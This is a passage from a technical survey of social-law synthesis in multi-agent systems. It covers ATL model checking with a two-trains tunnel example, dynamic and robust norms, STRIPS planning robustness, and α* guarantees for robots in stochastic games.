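Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, extend the approach to objectives written in ATL and to agents who may lie about what a ban costs them. The designer compensates agents for their bans, so a factory has reason to exaggerate. Wu and colleagues assume that the designer doesn't know an agent's cost per ban but knows how likely each possible cost is. To find the best law, the designer replaces each reported cost x with

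x + F(x) / f(x),

where F(x) is here the probability that the cost is at most x, and f is the probability density. The addition reflects the extra payment that agents must receive so that they have no reason to lie.

If every cost between 0 and some maximum is equally likely, this formula doubles the reported cost. In the factory example, the counted cost of the best law's bans then rises from 6 to 12, and the law's net benefit falls from 8 to 2. Having no bans is still worth 4, so the government would reject a law it would have adopted if it had known the true costs.

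Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best law in this setting is FP^NP-complete. A fast program could solve any problem in this class if it could get instant answers to a series of NP questions, such as "Is there a law with a net benefit of at least 8?" They too translate the problem into an integer linear program. Its size is polynomial in the size of the system's description, but the description lists a result for every joint action. With 100 agents who have two actions each, a single state has 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, so the method suits systems where few agents exist or few have a choice at any one time.

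Once the designer can find the best law, working out the payments takes relatively little extra computation. An agent's payment depends on how many bans it would receive if it reported a higher cost, and it could report infinitely many costs. But raising one agent's cost never changes which law is best among those that give it a particular number of bans. For an agent with three bans, the designer therefore has to solve only four more programs, one for each number of bans from zero to three.

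## How can a designer prove that a law meets its objective?

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved by hand that their traffic laws prevent collisions. Since the mid-2000s, logicians have used computers for such proofs, through a method called model checking. The designer describes the system as a graph and the objective as a formula, and a program checks whether the formula is true of the graph. A law is effective if it makes the objective true.

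### Two trains and a tunnel

*Social Laws in Alternating Time*, by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, gives the example of an eastbound and a westbound train that share a tunnel. The trains crash if both are in the tunnel at once. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel. At every step it either idles or moves on to the next stage, and after the tunnel it is away again.

Two trains with three stages each have 3 × 3 = 9 possible states between them. In the graph, each state is a point with arrows to the states that can follow it. Each train can move or idle, so up to four arrows leave each state, one for each joint action.

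A law deletes arrows from this graph. If it forbids a train to move in some state, it deletes every arrow out of that state on which that train moves. Suppose the law forbids the eastbound train to move when both trains are waiting. This deletes the arrow on which both trains move, which leads to a crash, but also the harmless one on which only the eastbound train moves.

The first law that van der Hoek and colleagues propose has three rules:

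1. If both trains are waiting, the eastbound train may not move.
2. If the westbound train is in the tunnel and the eastbound train is waiting, the eastbound train may not move.
3. If the eastbound train is in the tunnel and the westbound train is waiting, the westbound train may not move.

To check the law, one can list every way in which a crash could begin:

| State before the crash | Joint action that causes it | Rule that deletes the arrow |
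|---|---|---|
| Both waiting | both move | 1 |
| Eastbound waiting, westbound in the tunnel | eastbound moves, westbound idles | 2 |
| Eastbound in the tunnel, westbound waiting | westbound moves, eastbound idles | 3 |

No arrow now leads into a crash, so trains that start away from the tunnel never crash. A model checker does this kind of search automatically on graphs much too large for a table.

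### Writing the objective as a formula

"The trains never crash" is a claim about the whole future, so the designer needs a logic that can express time. Temporal logic has operators such as □ ("always"), ♦ ("eventually") and ○ ("in the next step"). In computation tree logic (CTL), each operator is paired with a quantifier meaning "on every path" or "on some path", where a path is an endless sequence of states that follows the arrows.

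Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces these two phrases with a statement about a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩♦p means that the agents in G can act in such a way that p eventually becomes true, whatever the others do. If G is empty, ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩□p means that p always holds, however the agents behave. If G contains all the agents, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩♦p means that they can bring p about by working together.

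Let S be the system, β the law, S † β the system without the arrows that β deletes, and q₀ the initial state. The law is effective for an objective φ if

S † β, q₀ ⊨ ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩□φ,

which means that φ always holds in the restricted system, whatever lawful actions the agents take. For the first objective, φ is "the trains are not both in the tunnel".

The three rules are effective for this objective, but so is a law that never lets either train move. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore add three requirements for each train i:

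- away → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩♦ waiting
- waiting → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩♦ (in the tunnel without a crash)
- in the tunnel → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○ away

A train that is away must be able to get to the tunnel, a waiting train must be able to enter safely, and a train in the tunnel must be able to leave in the next step. These new requirements are liveness goals, whereas "the trains are not both in the tunnel" is a safety goal. The standstill law fails the first requirement. The three rules fail the second, because the eastbound train may stay in the tunnel forever while the westbound train waits.

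Van der Hoek and colleagues respond with a fourth rule, that no train may idle in the tunnel, and present the resulting law as effective. But it is effective only with a fifth rule, that the westbound train may not idle when both trains are waiting. Without this rule, the westbound train could keep idling while rule 1 holds the eastbound train back, and the eastbound train would have no way to make sure that it ever gets in. With the fifth rule, the westbound train has to enter the tunnel and leave it again, and the eastbound train can go next.

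A designer can easily miss such a gap when reading a list of rules. A model checker finds it by working backwards from the states in which the eastbound train is safely in the tunnel, much as a designer can work backwards from a focal state in the 1995 model. With four rules, this search never reaches the state in which both trains are waiting.

### Checking a law, deciding whether one exists and constructing one

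Van der Hoek and colleagues define three problems. The effectiveness problem is to determine whether a given law is effective for a given objective. The feasibility problem is to determine whether any effective law exists. The synthesis problem is to construct an effective law or report that none exists. In each case, the law must leave every agent at least one action in every state.

| Problem | Any ATL objective | Objective about single states only |
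|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | polynomial | polynomial |
| Feasibility | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Synthesis | NP-hard | polynomial |

Checking effectiveness, or whether a given law meets its objective, is easy because the designer can delete the transitions the law forbids and run a model checker. Deciding feasibility, or whether any effective law exists, is as hard as finding a useful law in the 1995 model. It remains NP-complete for CTL objectives, even for universal ones, which only concern what holds on every path.

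"The trains are not both in the tunnel" belongs in the last column, because a single state is enough to tell whether it is true. An effective law for such an objective exists exactly when the agents could keep the objective true forever by cooperating. If they could, the designer picks one suitable joint action for each state and bans all the others. The model checker finds these joint actions while checking whether cooperation would work, so it also produces a law. However, that law can be extremely strict. For the trains, idling everywhere is one way to cooperate, so the model checker might return the standstill law.

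This shortcut fails when the objective is also about what agents can do. Suppose the designer wants the eastbound train to always be outside the tunnel but always able to enter it. Without a law, the train can stay outside forever and still be able to enter. But no law can guarantee both, because a law that ensures the train stays outside takes away its ability to enter.

A designer can also make permissions part of the objective. Van der Hoek and colleagues introduce statements of the form "this action is legal" for this purpose. "The trains never crash, and both may always move" is not feasible, because two waiting trains could both move and crash. "The trains never crash, and the eastbound train may always move" is feasible, as is the same objective for the westbound train. To find such laws with MOCHA, an existing model checker for ATL, van der Hoek and colleagues add "controllers" to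 the system that switch each action on or off. MOCHA can then search for a law by checking an ordinary ATL formula, which states that the controllers can keep the objective true.

Whether the objective is universal also affects how a designer checks it. A universal objective that is true of a system stays true when the designer adds bans, because removing paths can't create a new violation. An objective that requires some path to exist can become false when a ban deletes that path. A ban can make statements about what one agent can achieve either true or false. In the tunnel example, the fourth rule takes an option from each train but makes it possible for the other to get in.

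A designer can also name laws in the formulas themselves, and so compare several laws in one formula. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) presents a logic that allows this. The complexity of its model checking ranges from P-complete, which is solvable in polynomial time, to EXPTIME-hard, which is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. The complexity depends partly on whether the designer has already specified what the laws named in the formula forbid.

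### Laws that combine

Checking a law also takes polynomial time in the logic of Galimullin and Kuijer, where the condition for an action can be any ATL formula. Finding such a law is no harder than NP-complete, even though an ATL condition can be too long to check quickly. This is because Galimullin and Kuijer prove that if any formula can tell two situations apart, a formula of polynomial length can too, so a designer never needs an extremely long law.

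A designer can also combine these laws. One operation permits an action if either of two laws permits it, and another permits it only if both do. A third applies the laws one after the other, so that the second is evaluated on the system as changed by the first. For example, if the second law lets a train enter the tunnel only when it can be sure of getting out again, whether it may enter can depend on how the first law restricts the other train. The designer can also search for several laws at once, and each can appear anywhere in the objective.

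In their logic, a law that forbids an agent every action in some state does not apply to that agent there, so the agent may still take any action available to it. A law that bans everything therefore has no effect, whereas Shi and Naumov count it as useful.

### Laws that change over time

All the laws above are static, meaning that if they forbid an action in some state, they forbid it every time that state occurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that static laws are sometimes not enough. They describe a market in which a producer makes one item at a time and two customers each ask for another item as soon as they get one. The objective is that every request eventually succeeds.

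When both customers are waiting, a static law can forbid the producer from serving the first customer, forbid it from serving the second, or leave the choice open. Under either ban, one customer never gets anything. If the choice is open, the producer may serve the same customer every time. So no static law achieves the objective.

The solution is a dynamic law, which has its own internal state. The state can be the number of the customer whose turn it is. In each round, the producer must serve that customer if it is waiting, and the turn then passes to the next customer. The state can also be a queue. The trains do not need such a law, because a train that has just left the tunnel is away for at least one step, which gives the other train a chance to go in.

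A designer could also put the memory into the environment, for instance by installing a display that shows whose turn it is. A static law could then refer to the display, as traffic rules refer to traffic lights. But somebody still has to work out what to remember, which is already part of the search for a dynamic law.

This makes the search harder. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable dynamic law exists for a CTL objective is EXPTIME-complete. Problems in this class are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this remains unproven. In the worst case, the number of internal states the law needs grows exponentially with the size of the system.

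Richer objectives require even more computing time. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, use ATL*, an extension of ATL in which the temporal operators combine freely, so that a designer can require a train to get through the tunnel infinitely often. They represent a dynamic law as a Mealy machine, an automaton that updates its internal state with each input and here outputs a set of bans. Their method needs (k + 1)-fold exponential time, where k measures how often statements about what agents can and cannot enforce alternate inside the objective. In typical cases k is 1 or 2, so the time is doubly or triply exponential. For an input of size 10, the single exponential 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while the double exponential, 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, has 309 digits.

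Alechina and colleagues also consider the problem of meeting a new objective by removing existing norms. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it too needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) uses norms to enforce equilibria, in which no agent gains by deviating alone, and accounts for the cost of implementing them. The procedures need between doubly and triply exponential time. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli) also looks for a low-cost norm that meets its objective, since high costs may make enforcement uneconomic or deter people from using the system. All these complexity figures are worst cases and partly reflect how expressive the objectives are, so they do not show how much harder dynamic laws are in themselves.

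An agent that joins later may not know which law is in force. Huang and colleagues assume that it knows the possible laws but not the internal state, and observes only part of what happens. In their market, a newcomer cannot tell the turn-taking law from the queue if everybody keeps asking for the same item, because both laws serve the customers in the same order. If the newcomer can cancel its request and ask again, it can tell which law is in force by doing this at least twice.

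A designer can quickly check whether a newcomer will recognise the law however the newcomer behaves, by looking for two endless sequences of events that look the same to the newcomer but occur under different laws. Checking whether a newcomer could recognise the law by behaving cleverly is harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

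### Who has to obey?

An agent may break a law because a message never reached it, because it has something to gain, or because it is a computer virus. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) therefore ask whether a law still achieves its objective when some agents disobey. In their model, when an agent disobeys, the effect is the same as lifting all the bans on it. The designer can restore the arrows those bans deleted and run the model checker again.

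Their model lets only one agent act at a time, but the idea carries over to the trains. This table shows whether a crash is possible:

| Who obeys | Rules 1 to 3 | Rules 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains | no | no |
| Only the eastbound train | yes | no |
| Only the westbound train | yes | yes |
| Neither | yes | yes |

Under rules 1 to 3, the eastbound train may idle in the tunnel, so a disobedient westbound train can run into it. Under all five rules, the eastbound train leaves the tunnel at once and never enters when the westbound train is inside or about to enter, so it can prevent a crash by itself. If the eastbound train disobeys, both trains may enter together.

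Ågotnes and colleagues call a group of agents sufficient if the law achieves its objective whenever all of them obey, whatever the others do. They call a group necessary if the law fails whenever any member disobeys. The eastbound train alone is both sufficient and necessary for preventing crashes under the five rules. Both trains are necessary for the stronger objective, because a westbound train that stays in the tunnel forever keeps the eastbound train out.

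A designer who trusts only the eastbound train can prevent crashes with three bans on that train: rule 1, rule 2 and the ban on idling in the tunnel. This law has as many rules as the first one but depends on only one train.

A designer can also ask how many agents may disobey, rather than which ones must obey. The resilience of a law is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whichever they are, without making the law fail. For preventing crashes, both laws in the table have a resilience of zero, because the eastbound train might be the one that disobeys, so resilience alone does not show how the two laws differ.

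The designer could guard against disobedience by either train by giving the westbound train the same three bans as the eastbound one. Either train could then prevent a crash on its own. But if both obey and arrive together, each has to let the other go first, and they wait forever. A more complicated law avoids this by letting the eastbound train approach only while the westbound train is in the tunnel, and requiring the eastbound train to enter as soon as the tunnel is free. Under this law, the eastbound train can run only if the westbound one does.

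### Spare bans as insurance

A minimal law fails if any of its bans is removed. This makes it fragile, because it depends on every agent with a ban obeying. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between minimality and robustness.

In the three-factory example, L1 bars one factory from dumping each day, so the fish may die if any factory disobeys. L0 bars two factories each day, which looked needlessly strict when everyone obeyed. But if one of them ignores the law, the other still doesn't dump, and the fish survive. L0 therefore has a resilience of one. Lifting its extra bans would give the factories more freedom but remove this protection.

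The main example in *Robust Normative Systems* is a computer room at a conference, with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a PC, and d only a scanner. They take turns, and each picks up one useful device at a time. Once an agent has everything it needs, the law requires it to give all its devices back at its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again.

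Agents a and b must both obey, because either could keep the only printer. Their obedience is not enough, though, since c and d could keep both scanners. If c or d also obeys, one scanner stays in circulation and everybody gets a turn. Three obedient agents are therefore enough only if they include a and b, so the resilience is zero. If a leaves, obedience from any two of the remaining three is enough, and the resilience rises to one. If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, two of them can disobey without defeating the objective, because the third PC still circulates.

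For some systems, a list or number of agents does not adequately describe who must obey a law for it to succeed. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They introduce a small logical language for such conditions and show that it can describe any pattern of obedience under which a law succeeds.

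### How hard is it to check robustness?

With n agents, there are 2ⁿ groups that might obey. Checking whether a given group is sufficient is co-NP-complete, and so is checking whether it is necessary. For problems in co-NP, a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly from a counterexample. For sufficiency, this can be a larger group that contains the given one and whose obedience does not achieve the objective. Checking whether any k agents are enough, or whether a condition like the one for the plant is correct, is also co-NP-complete.

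To prove that a group is sufficient, a designer has to check the cases in which others obey too, because additional obedience can make the objective fail. Suppose the law forbids both trains ever to move, and the objective is that some train can get into the tunnel. The eastbound train can still enter if only the westbound train obeys, but neither can enter if both obey. The westbound train is therefore not sufficient.

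This cannot happen with universal objectives such as "the trains never crash", because when more agents obey the law, they only remove possible paths. For these objectives, a single run of the model checker shows whether a group is sufficient, and it takes polynomial time. Many safety goals are of this kind.

It is harder to determine whether there is any law for which a given group of reliable agents is sufficient. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above NP. The designer has to search for a law and, for each candidate, consider every larger group that might obey it. Even with a program that answered NP questions instantly, the search would still be as hard as an NP-complete problem.

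### From the model to the railway

A model checker's proof applies only to the graph, which may leave out something important. According to the table above, the eastbound train can prevent every crash under the five rules, even when the westbound train disobeys and enters the tunnel in the same step that the eastbound train leaves it. The model treats this as safe because the trains are not both in the tunnel before or after the step. On a real line, they might meet at the eastern entrance. If the designer added a stage for clearing the tunnel, the model checker would find this crash.

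The model also has no action for reversing, and it assumes that a train that should move can move. If the eastbound train breaks down in the tunnel, it cannot obey the fourth rule. The designer can add breakdowns to the model, but only after thinking of them. Rule 1 requires the eastbound train to know that another train is waiting at the far end of the tunnel, but the graph does not show how the eastbound train would find this out.

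Even with an accurate model, the formula may not express what the designer wants. The objective "the trains never crash" allowed the standstill law. The stronger objective rules out that law, but like the definitions of a useful law, it sets no deadline and is compatible with an empty timetable.

Designers also have a reason to leave things out of the graph, because it grows exponentially with the number of trains. With three stages per train, two trains have 9 states, but 20 trains have about 3.5 billion. Model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the graph, so checking can also take exponentially longer as trains are added. A designer may have to merge stages or ignore some trains to make the check feasible, and each simplification can cause the check to miss a crash.

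A designer could reduce this dependence on a single model by looking for a law that achieves its objective in every model. Galimullin and Kuijer call this global synthesis and suggest it for future research, but they expect it to need far more computation than finding a law for one model.

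## When can each agent plan as if it were alone?

The growth in joint actions makes large systems hard to plan in as well as hard to check. Ten agents with four possible actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions at each step, or about a million. Since 2017, researchers in automated planning have studied laws that let each agent plan as if it were alone. If every agent obeys such a law, each agent's plan will still work when the others are present.

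Here, every plan that would work for an agent alone must also work when other agents are present. This requirement is stronger than the earlier ones. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz require only that each agent have some lawful strategy that is sure to achieve its goal, and the agent may have to think hard about the others to find it.

### Technicians who share a toolbox

*Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) describes agents in a variant of STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can act, and it adds some facts and deletes others. For example, a technician can take a hammer out of a toolbox only if the hammer is in the toolbox. Taking it out deletes that fact and adds the fact that the technician is holding the hammer.

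Each agent has its own goal, chooses a complete plan in advance and then carries it out one action at a time. A scheduler decides which agent acts next. Karpas and colleagues do not assume that the scheduler is fair, so a good law has to work for every possible order of actions.

In the main example, technicians walk around and repair machines with shared tools. If one technician leaves a hammer next to a machine, another who planned to take it from the toolbox will fail. A law can require technicians to return tools to the toolbox, but the hammer may still be in use when the second technician comes for it. The law can therefore mark a precondition as one to wait for, and the scheduler then delays the action until the precondition is true. Waiting only makes sense for facts that the agent can sense and that somebody else will make true.

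Waiting can lead to deadlock. One technician may hold tool A and wait for tool B while another holds B and waits for A. Karpas and colleagues prevent this with three rules:

1. A technician may put a tool down only at the toolbox.
2. A technician must not be holding a tool at the end.
3. A technician may hold only one tool at a time.

The second rule adds a condition to each technician's goal, so a law in this model can do more than ban actions.

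### Rational and adversarial robustness

Karpas and colleagues define two standards for such a law. A law is rationally robust if, when each agent chooses any plan that would work for it alone, all agents reach their goals regardless of the order in which the scheduler runs the plans. It is adversarially robust if each agent reaches its goal even when the others disregard their own goals and may take any lawful actions.

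The three rules for technicians are rationally robust but, by these definitions, not adversarially robust. A technician who only wants to obstruct the others could take the only hammer and keep it without breaking any of the bans. The rule about the end state does not restrain an agent that doesn't care about its goal. Adversarial robustness differs from the robustness to disobedience in the previous section because even these hostile agents obey the law's bans.

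A law that bans everything would pass both tests, because no agent would have a plan that could go wrong. The designer therefore has to check separately that each agent can reach its goal alone.

### Any plan found is a counterexample

To test a law, Karpas and colleagues translate it into a planning problem in which each solution is a way the law can fail. They can give this problem to existing planning software. Any plan the software finds shows exactly how the law fails. If the software proves that no plan exists, the law is rationally robust.

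The translation works as follows for n agents:

1. It makes n + 1 copies of every fact. Each agent has a local copy, which records what would be true if that agent had acted alone. A global copy records what is true when they all act.
2. It makes three versions of each action. In one version, the action succeeds in the global copy. In another, it fails because a precondition is false there. In the third, the agent waits for a fact that never becomes true. In the local copy, the action succeeds in every version.
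3. The planner's goal is that every agent reaches its goal in its local copy, while in the global copy an action fails, an agent misses its goal or an agent waits forever.

Suppose the technicians are allowed to hold several tools at once. The planner can let the first technician take A and the second take B, and then choose the waiting version of each technician's next action. In the local copies, both technicians get both tools and repair their machines, but in the global copy they are stuck. The planner has found a deadlock that shows the designer which rule is missing.

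The translated problem is only about n times as large as the original. The designer can use the same method to check adversarial robustness by taking each agent in turn and merging all the others into a single opponent. This opponent's goal is always true, so it may do anything lawful.

An earlier version of the paper by Karpas and colleagues shows how a designer can use the counterexamples. In its example, cars reach a junction from four sides, and each has the goal of driving straight on.

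| Law | What the planner found |
|---|---|
| No law | a crash |
| Wait until the next position is clear | a deadlock |
| Also give way to a car on the right | a deadlock when cars arrive from all four sides |
| Only cars from the north and south give way, and nobody enters a blocked junction | no counterexample, so the law is robust |

Each run took a fraction of a second. The third law resembles a rule that human drivers use, and its flaw appears only when all four entrances are occupied.

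### Tests on planning benchmarks

For larger tests, Karpas and colleagues used the technicians example and three sets of problems from a planning competition. Each competition problem had one common goal, so the researchers divided its parts among the agents. They left out problems in which some agent could not reach its goal alone. They compared FF, a planner designed to find plans, with three planners designed to prove that no plan exists. Each run had a 30-minute limit.

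The table shows how many counterexamples FF found in the original problems and how many laws M&S, the most successful of the other three planners, proved robust.

| Domain | Problems | Counterexamples found without a law | Laws proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and tools | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Drivers, trucks and packages | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| Aircraft and passengers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Robot arms stacking blocks | 20 | 20 | no robust law found |

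M&S found no counterexample in any of the 71 original problems, while FF proved only 32 of the 51 robust laws. Karpas and colleagues therefore recommend combining both kinds of planner, since a designer doesn't know beforehand whether a law is robust.

The aircraft needed only a simple law that assigns each passenger to one aircraft. A law for the drivers was much harder to find, and Karpas and colleagues describe ten attempts. They first let drivers use only the trucks and packages in their own goals, but some drivers had no truck. When they let drivers share trucks, one driver could move a package that another had already delivered. Once they banned this, two drivers could still try to board the same truck. When they made the second driver wait, the truck became free somewhere else. The law that worked also limits each driver to boarding one truck.

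No reasonable law worked for the robot arms. Suppose one arm has to put block A on block B, and another has to put B on C. Each task is easy on its own, but doing both means building a three-block tower in the right order. The arms have to cooperate to do that, and these laws only stop agents from interfering with each other.

Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas later extended the method to numeric variables. Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions*, give one translation for problems with and without such variables. It is usually somewhat slower than the 2017 translation, but it verified ten robust laws for aircraft, while the older one verified eight. Tuisov and colleagues call a robust law for the drivers unworkable because drivers without a truck depend on others to return one. This claim is hard to reconcile with the law that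 Karpas and colleagues had verified.

### Searching for a law through its failures

Counterexamples can also guide a program that searches for a law. The program in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) starts with no bans and checks for robustness. If the check produces a counterexample, the program tries banning one of the actions in it and checks again. It continues until it finds a robust law or runs out of possibilities.

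At each step, the program only needs to consider banning actions in the counterexample, because every robust law must ban at least one of them. Otherwise the agents could still choose the same plans and fail in the same way. If there are 800 actions and the counterexample contains 30, the program considers 30 bans instead of 800. The requirement to ban at least one action in the counterexample is the hitting-set condition from Shi and Naumov's model, except that the designer here doesn't have a list of prohibited outcomes and discovers them one at a time.

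The program also discards any law that leaves some agent without a plan, along with every stricter law. Neither shortcut can rule out all the robust laws, so the program will find one if one exists, given enough time.

The most successful version decides which bans to try first by counting how often each action has appeared in counterexamples so far, giving two points for an appearance before the failure and one for an appearance after it. Counterexamples from one part of the search therefore help in the others.

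Nir and colleagues tested eight versions on 91 problems from five domains, limiting each search to 30 minutes. The best version solved 18 problems, and all eight together solved 22. For 18 of these 22, the searches found a robust law. For the other four, all about taxis, they proved that none exists. These proofs cover only laws that consist of bans on actions, so a law that makes taxis wait might still work.

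The faster searches tended to produce stricter laws. On the six problems that every version solved, the search that tries smaller laws before larger ones averaged 394 seconds and 3.2 bans per law. The version that counts actions averaged 148 seconds and 16.2 bans. For one problem with technicians, it banned 25 actions when three bans were enough.

An additional ban cannot create a conflict in this setting, since it only removes plans an agent could choose. The program can add many unnecessary bans without making the law fail, as long as every agent still has some plan. A designer who wants a minimal law can then lift the bans one at a time, repeating the check after each one.

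Each ban also applies to a single concrete action, such as a particular aircraft picking up a particular passenger in a particular city. Twenty-five bans of this kind are harder to understand than "put tools back in the toolbox", and they don't carry over to a workshop with different tools. *Verification and Automated Construction of Social Laws for MAPF (Student Abstract)* (Mestek, 2026) deals with general rules for multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF), the problem of moving agents to their destinations without collisions. It proposes ways to verify laws made of ordered rules, as a step towards constructing them automatically.

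### When actions have uncertain results

Real robots can slip, so the same action can have different effects in the same state, and some ways of reaching a goal are better than others. The planning models above leave out both facts. To account for them, *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an agent's planned utility it keeps when the others are present.

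The model is a stochastic game. All agents act at once, their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state, and every agent receives a reward at each step. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. An agent can wait by doing nothing for a step, so the law needs no special provision for waiting.

Each agent also has a default behaviour, usually doing nothing. To plan as if alone, an agent assumes all the others will follow their default behaviour. Fernandez and colleagues call the resulting problem the agent's single-agent projection. It is a Markov decision process, a standard model of one decision-maker whose actions can have uncertain results, and established methods can solve it. In a game of ten agents with four actions each, the agent compares four actions in each state instead of about a million joint actions.

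Let Eᵢ be the expected utility of agent i's best policy in its projection, where a policy assigns an action to every state. Fernandez and colleagues call Eᵢ the guaranteed utility, although they point out that it isn't strictly guaranteed. The agent would get it if the others kept to their default behaviour.

In reality, the others are also carrying out the policies that are best in their own projections. Let Fᵢ be the lowest expected utility that agent i can end up with when all the agents do this. An agent may have several equally good policies, so Fᵢ assumes the combination that is worst for agent i. A system is α-robust if every agent always keeps at least a fraction α of its planned utility. The highest such fraction is

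α* = minᵢ Fᵢ / Eᵢ

Suppose two agents could each earn 10 alone. In the worst case, the first still earns 5 and the second 9. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.9, and α* is the smaller one, 0.5, because it reflects the agent that loses the largest share. Both agents can therefore count on at least 0.5 × 10 = 5, though the second can count on 9.

### How to compute α*

The algorithm has two stages:

1. For each agent, solve the single-agent projection. This gives Eᵢ and, for every state, the set of actions that are optimal for the agent there.
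2. For each agent i, build a worst-case problem. It uses the real game, in which everybody acts, but allows each agent only the actions from its optimal sets. Find the joint behaviour that gives agent i the least. This gives Fᵢ, and the smallest ratio Fᵢ / Eᵢ is α*.

The worst-case problem is also a Markov decision process, because a single imaginary controller chooses for all the agents. It covers every combination of optimal policies, since an agent can choose any optimal action in one state without affecting which actions are optimal in another.

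This requires every agent to act optimally in every state, including states it would never reach alone. Another agent may push it off its planned course, and the algorithm has to account for what it will do then.

If the designer can solve the projections only approximately, the algorithm can include every action that might be optimal. The extra actions can only make the worst case worse, so the result is a lower bound on α*. Fernandez and colleagues use this version in practice because numerical methods stop after a finite number of steps.

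### Two robots on four squares

The smallest example is a 2 by 2 grid. A blue robot starts in the north-west corner and earns 1 for reaching the south-east corner. A red robot earns 1 for making the opposite trip. If they enter the same square, they collide, and neither earns anything more.

Without a law, each robot can go through the north-east or the south-west corner. If both choose the same corner, they collide there after one step, so neither can guarantee itself more than 0. Under a law that permits only clockwise moves, the blue robot goes through the north-east and the red robot through the south-west. Both arrive, so each can guarantee itself 1. A law that permits only anticlockwise moves would work equally well.

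The example doesn't quite fit the definition of a projection, because a robot that does nothing would stand on the other's goal square. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by starting the robots outside the grid and having them drop in. Each robot then plans for an empty grid. Without a law, E is 1 and F is 0 (ignoring the discount), so α* is 0. The clockwise law makes E and F equal, which raises α* to 1.

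### Experiments on longer grids

The experiments use two robots on grids of 2 by n squares. A robot moves to its intended square with probability p, and otherwise to one of the other neighbouring squares. The penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.99. Both robots leave the grid when they reach their destinations.

Fernandez and colleagues define α* for positive rewards, but the values here are costs. If a robot expects a cost of 10 and its worst-case cost is 20, F / E is 2, so the ratio has to be inverted to give 0.5. They mention that α* can also be defined for costs, but don't give the definition.

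They compare four scenarios:

- Parallel lanes: both robots travel east, each in its own lane.
- Opposite lanes: one robot travels east and the other west, in separate lanes.
- Switching corners: the robots start in diagonally opposite corners and have to swap places.
- Switching corners with a law: the robots may move only clockwise and must change lanes at the last possible point.

If moves never fail (p = 1), α* is 1 in both scenarios with separate lanes, because each robot has only one best route. α* is low when the robots switch corners without a law, because they can change lanes anywhere and may collide. The clockwise law raises it to 1. If moves can fail, α* is below 1 in every scenario.

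### Should robots always move slowly?

In a second set of experiments, robots choose between two speeds. A slow move costs 2 and always succeeds, while a fast move costs 1 and succeeds with probability p. Fernandez and colleagues compare the cost a robot can count on with and without a law that robots must always move slowly.

| Scenario | Fast moves never fail | Fast moves succeed 60% or 80% of the time |
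|---|---|---|
| Parallel lanes | slow law costs utility | no difference |
| Opposite lanes | slow law costs utility | slow law helps |
| Switching corners, clockwise law | slow law costs utility | helps on small grids, costs utility on larger ones |
| Switching corners, no clockwise law | slow law costs utility | slow law costs utility |

When fast moves never fail, going slowly prevents nothing and doubles the cost of each move. It also doesn't help when robots switch corners without the clockwise law, because they collide by choosing conflicting routes, which they can do at any speed.

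When robots travel in opposite lanes, the slow law prevents them from slipping into each other as they pass. The clockwise law also makes robots pass in separate lanes, but on a large grid moving slowly does more harm than good, probably because a robot has to do it on every square, while the two robots pass each other only once. Fernandez and colleagues suggest a law that slows robots only when another is nearby.

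In parallel lanes, the slow law does not change the cost a robot can count on, even though it guarantees an α* of 1. A high α* means only that a robot gets most of what it planned for, and under the slow law it plans for a slow trip.

A designer should therefore not choose a law by its α* alone. An agent is guaranteed α* × Eᵢ, and a strict law can raise α* while lowering Eᵢ. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of limiting self-driving cars to 10 miles per hour. Suppose this limit gives an α* of 1 and an Eᵢ of 4, while a looser law gives an α* of 0.6 and an Eᵢ of 10. The looser law is better for the agent because it guarantees 6 instead of 4. If the agents' interests differ, the designer still has to decide whose guarantee matters most.

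### What the guarantee depends on

α* can be high even when rare disasters occur, because it is based on averages. In the experiments, a collision in one of every hundred trips adds about as much to the average cost as one extra step per trip. A designer who wants no collisions has to check for them separately.

The result can also depend on tiny differences in reward. On the 2 by 2 grid, if the blue robot slightly prefers the north-east corner and the red robot the south-west, each has only one optimal route, and α* is 1 without any law. If both slightly prefer the north-east, they are certain to collide. The analysis also excludes any route even 1% worse than the best. Fernandez and colleagues say it would be easy to include all actions within some margin of the optimum, but their experiments don't do this.

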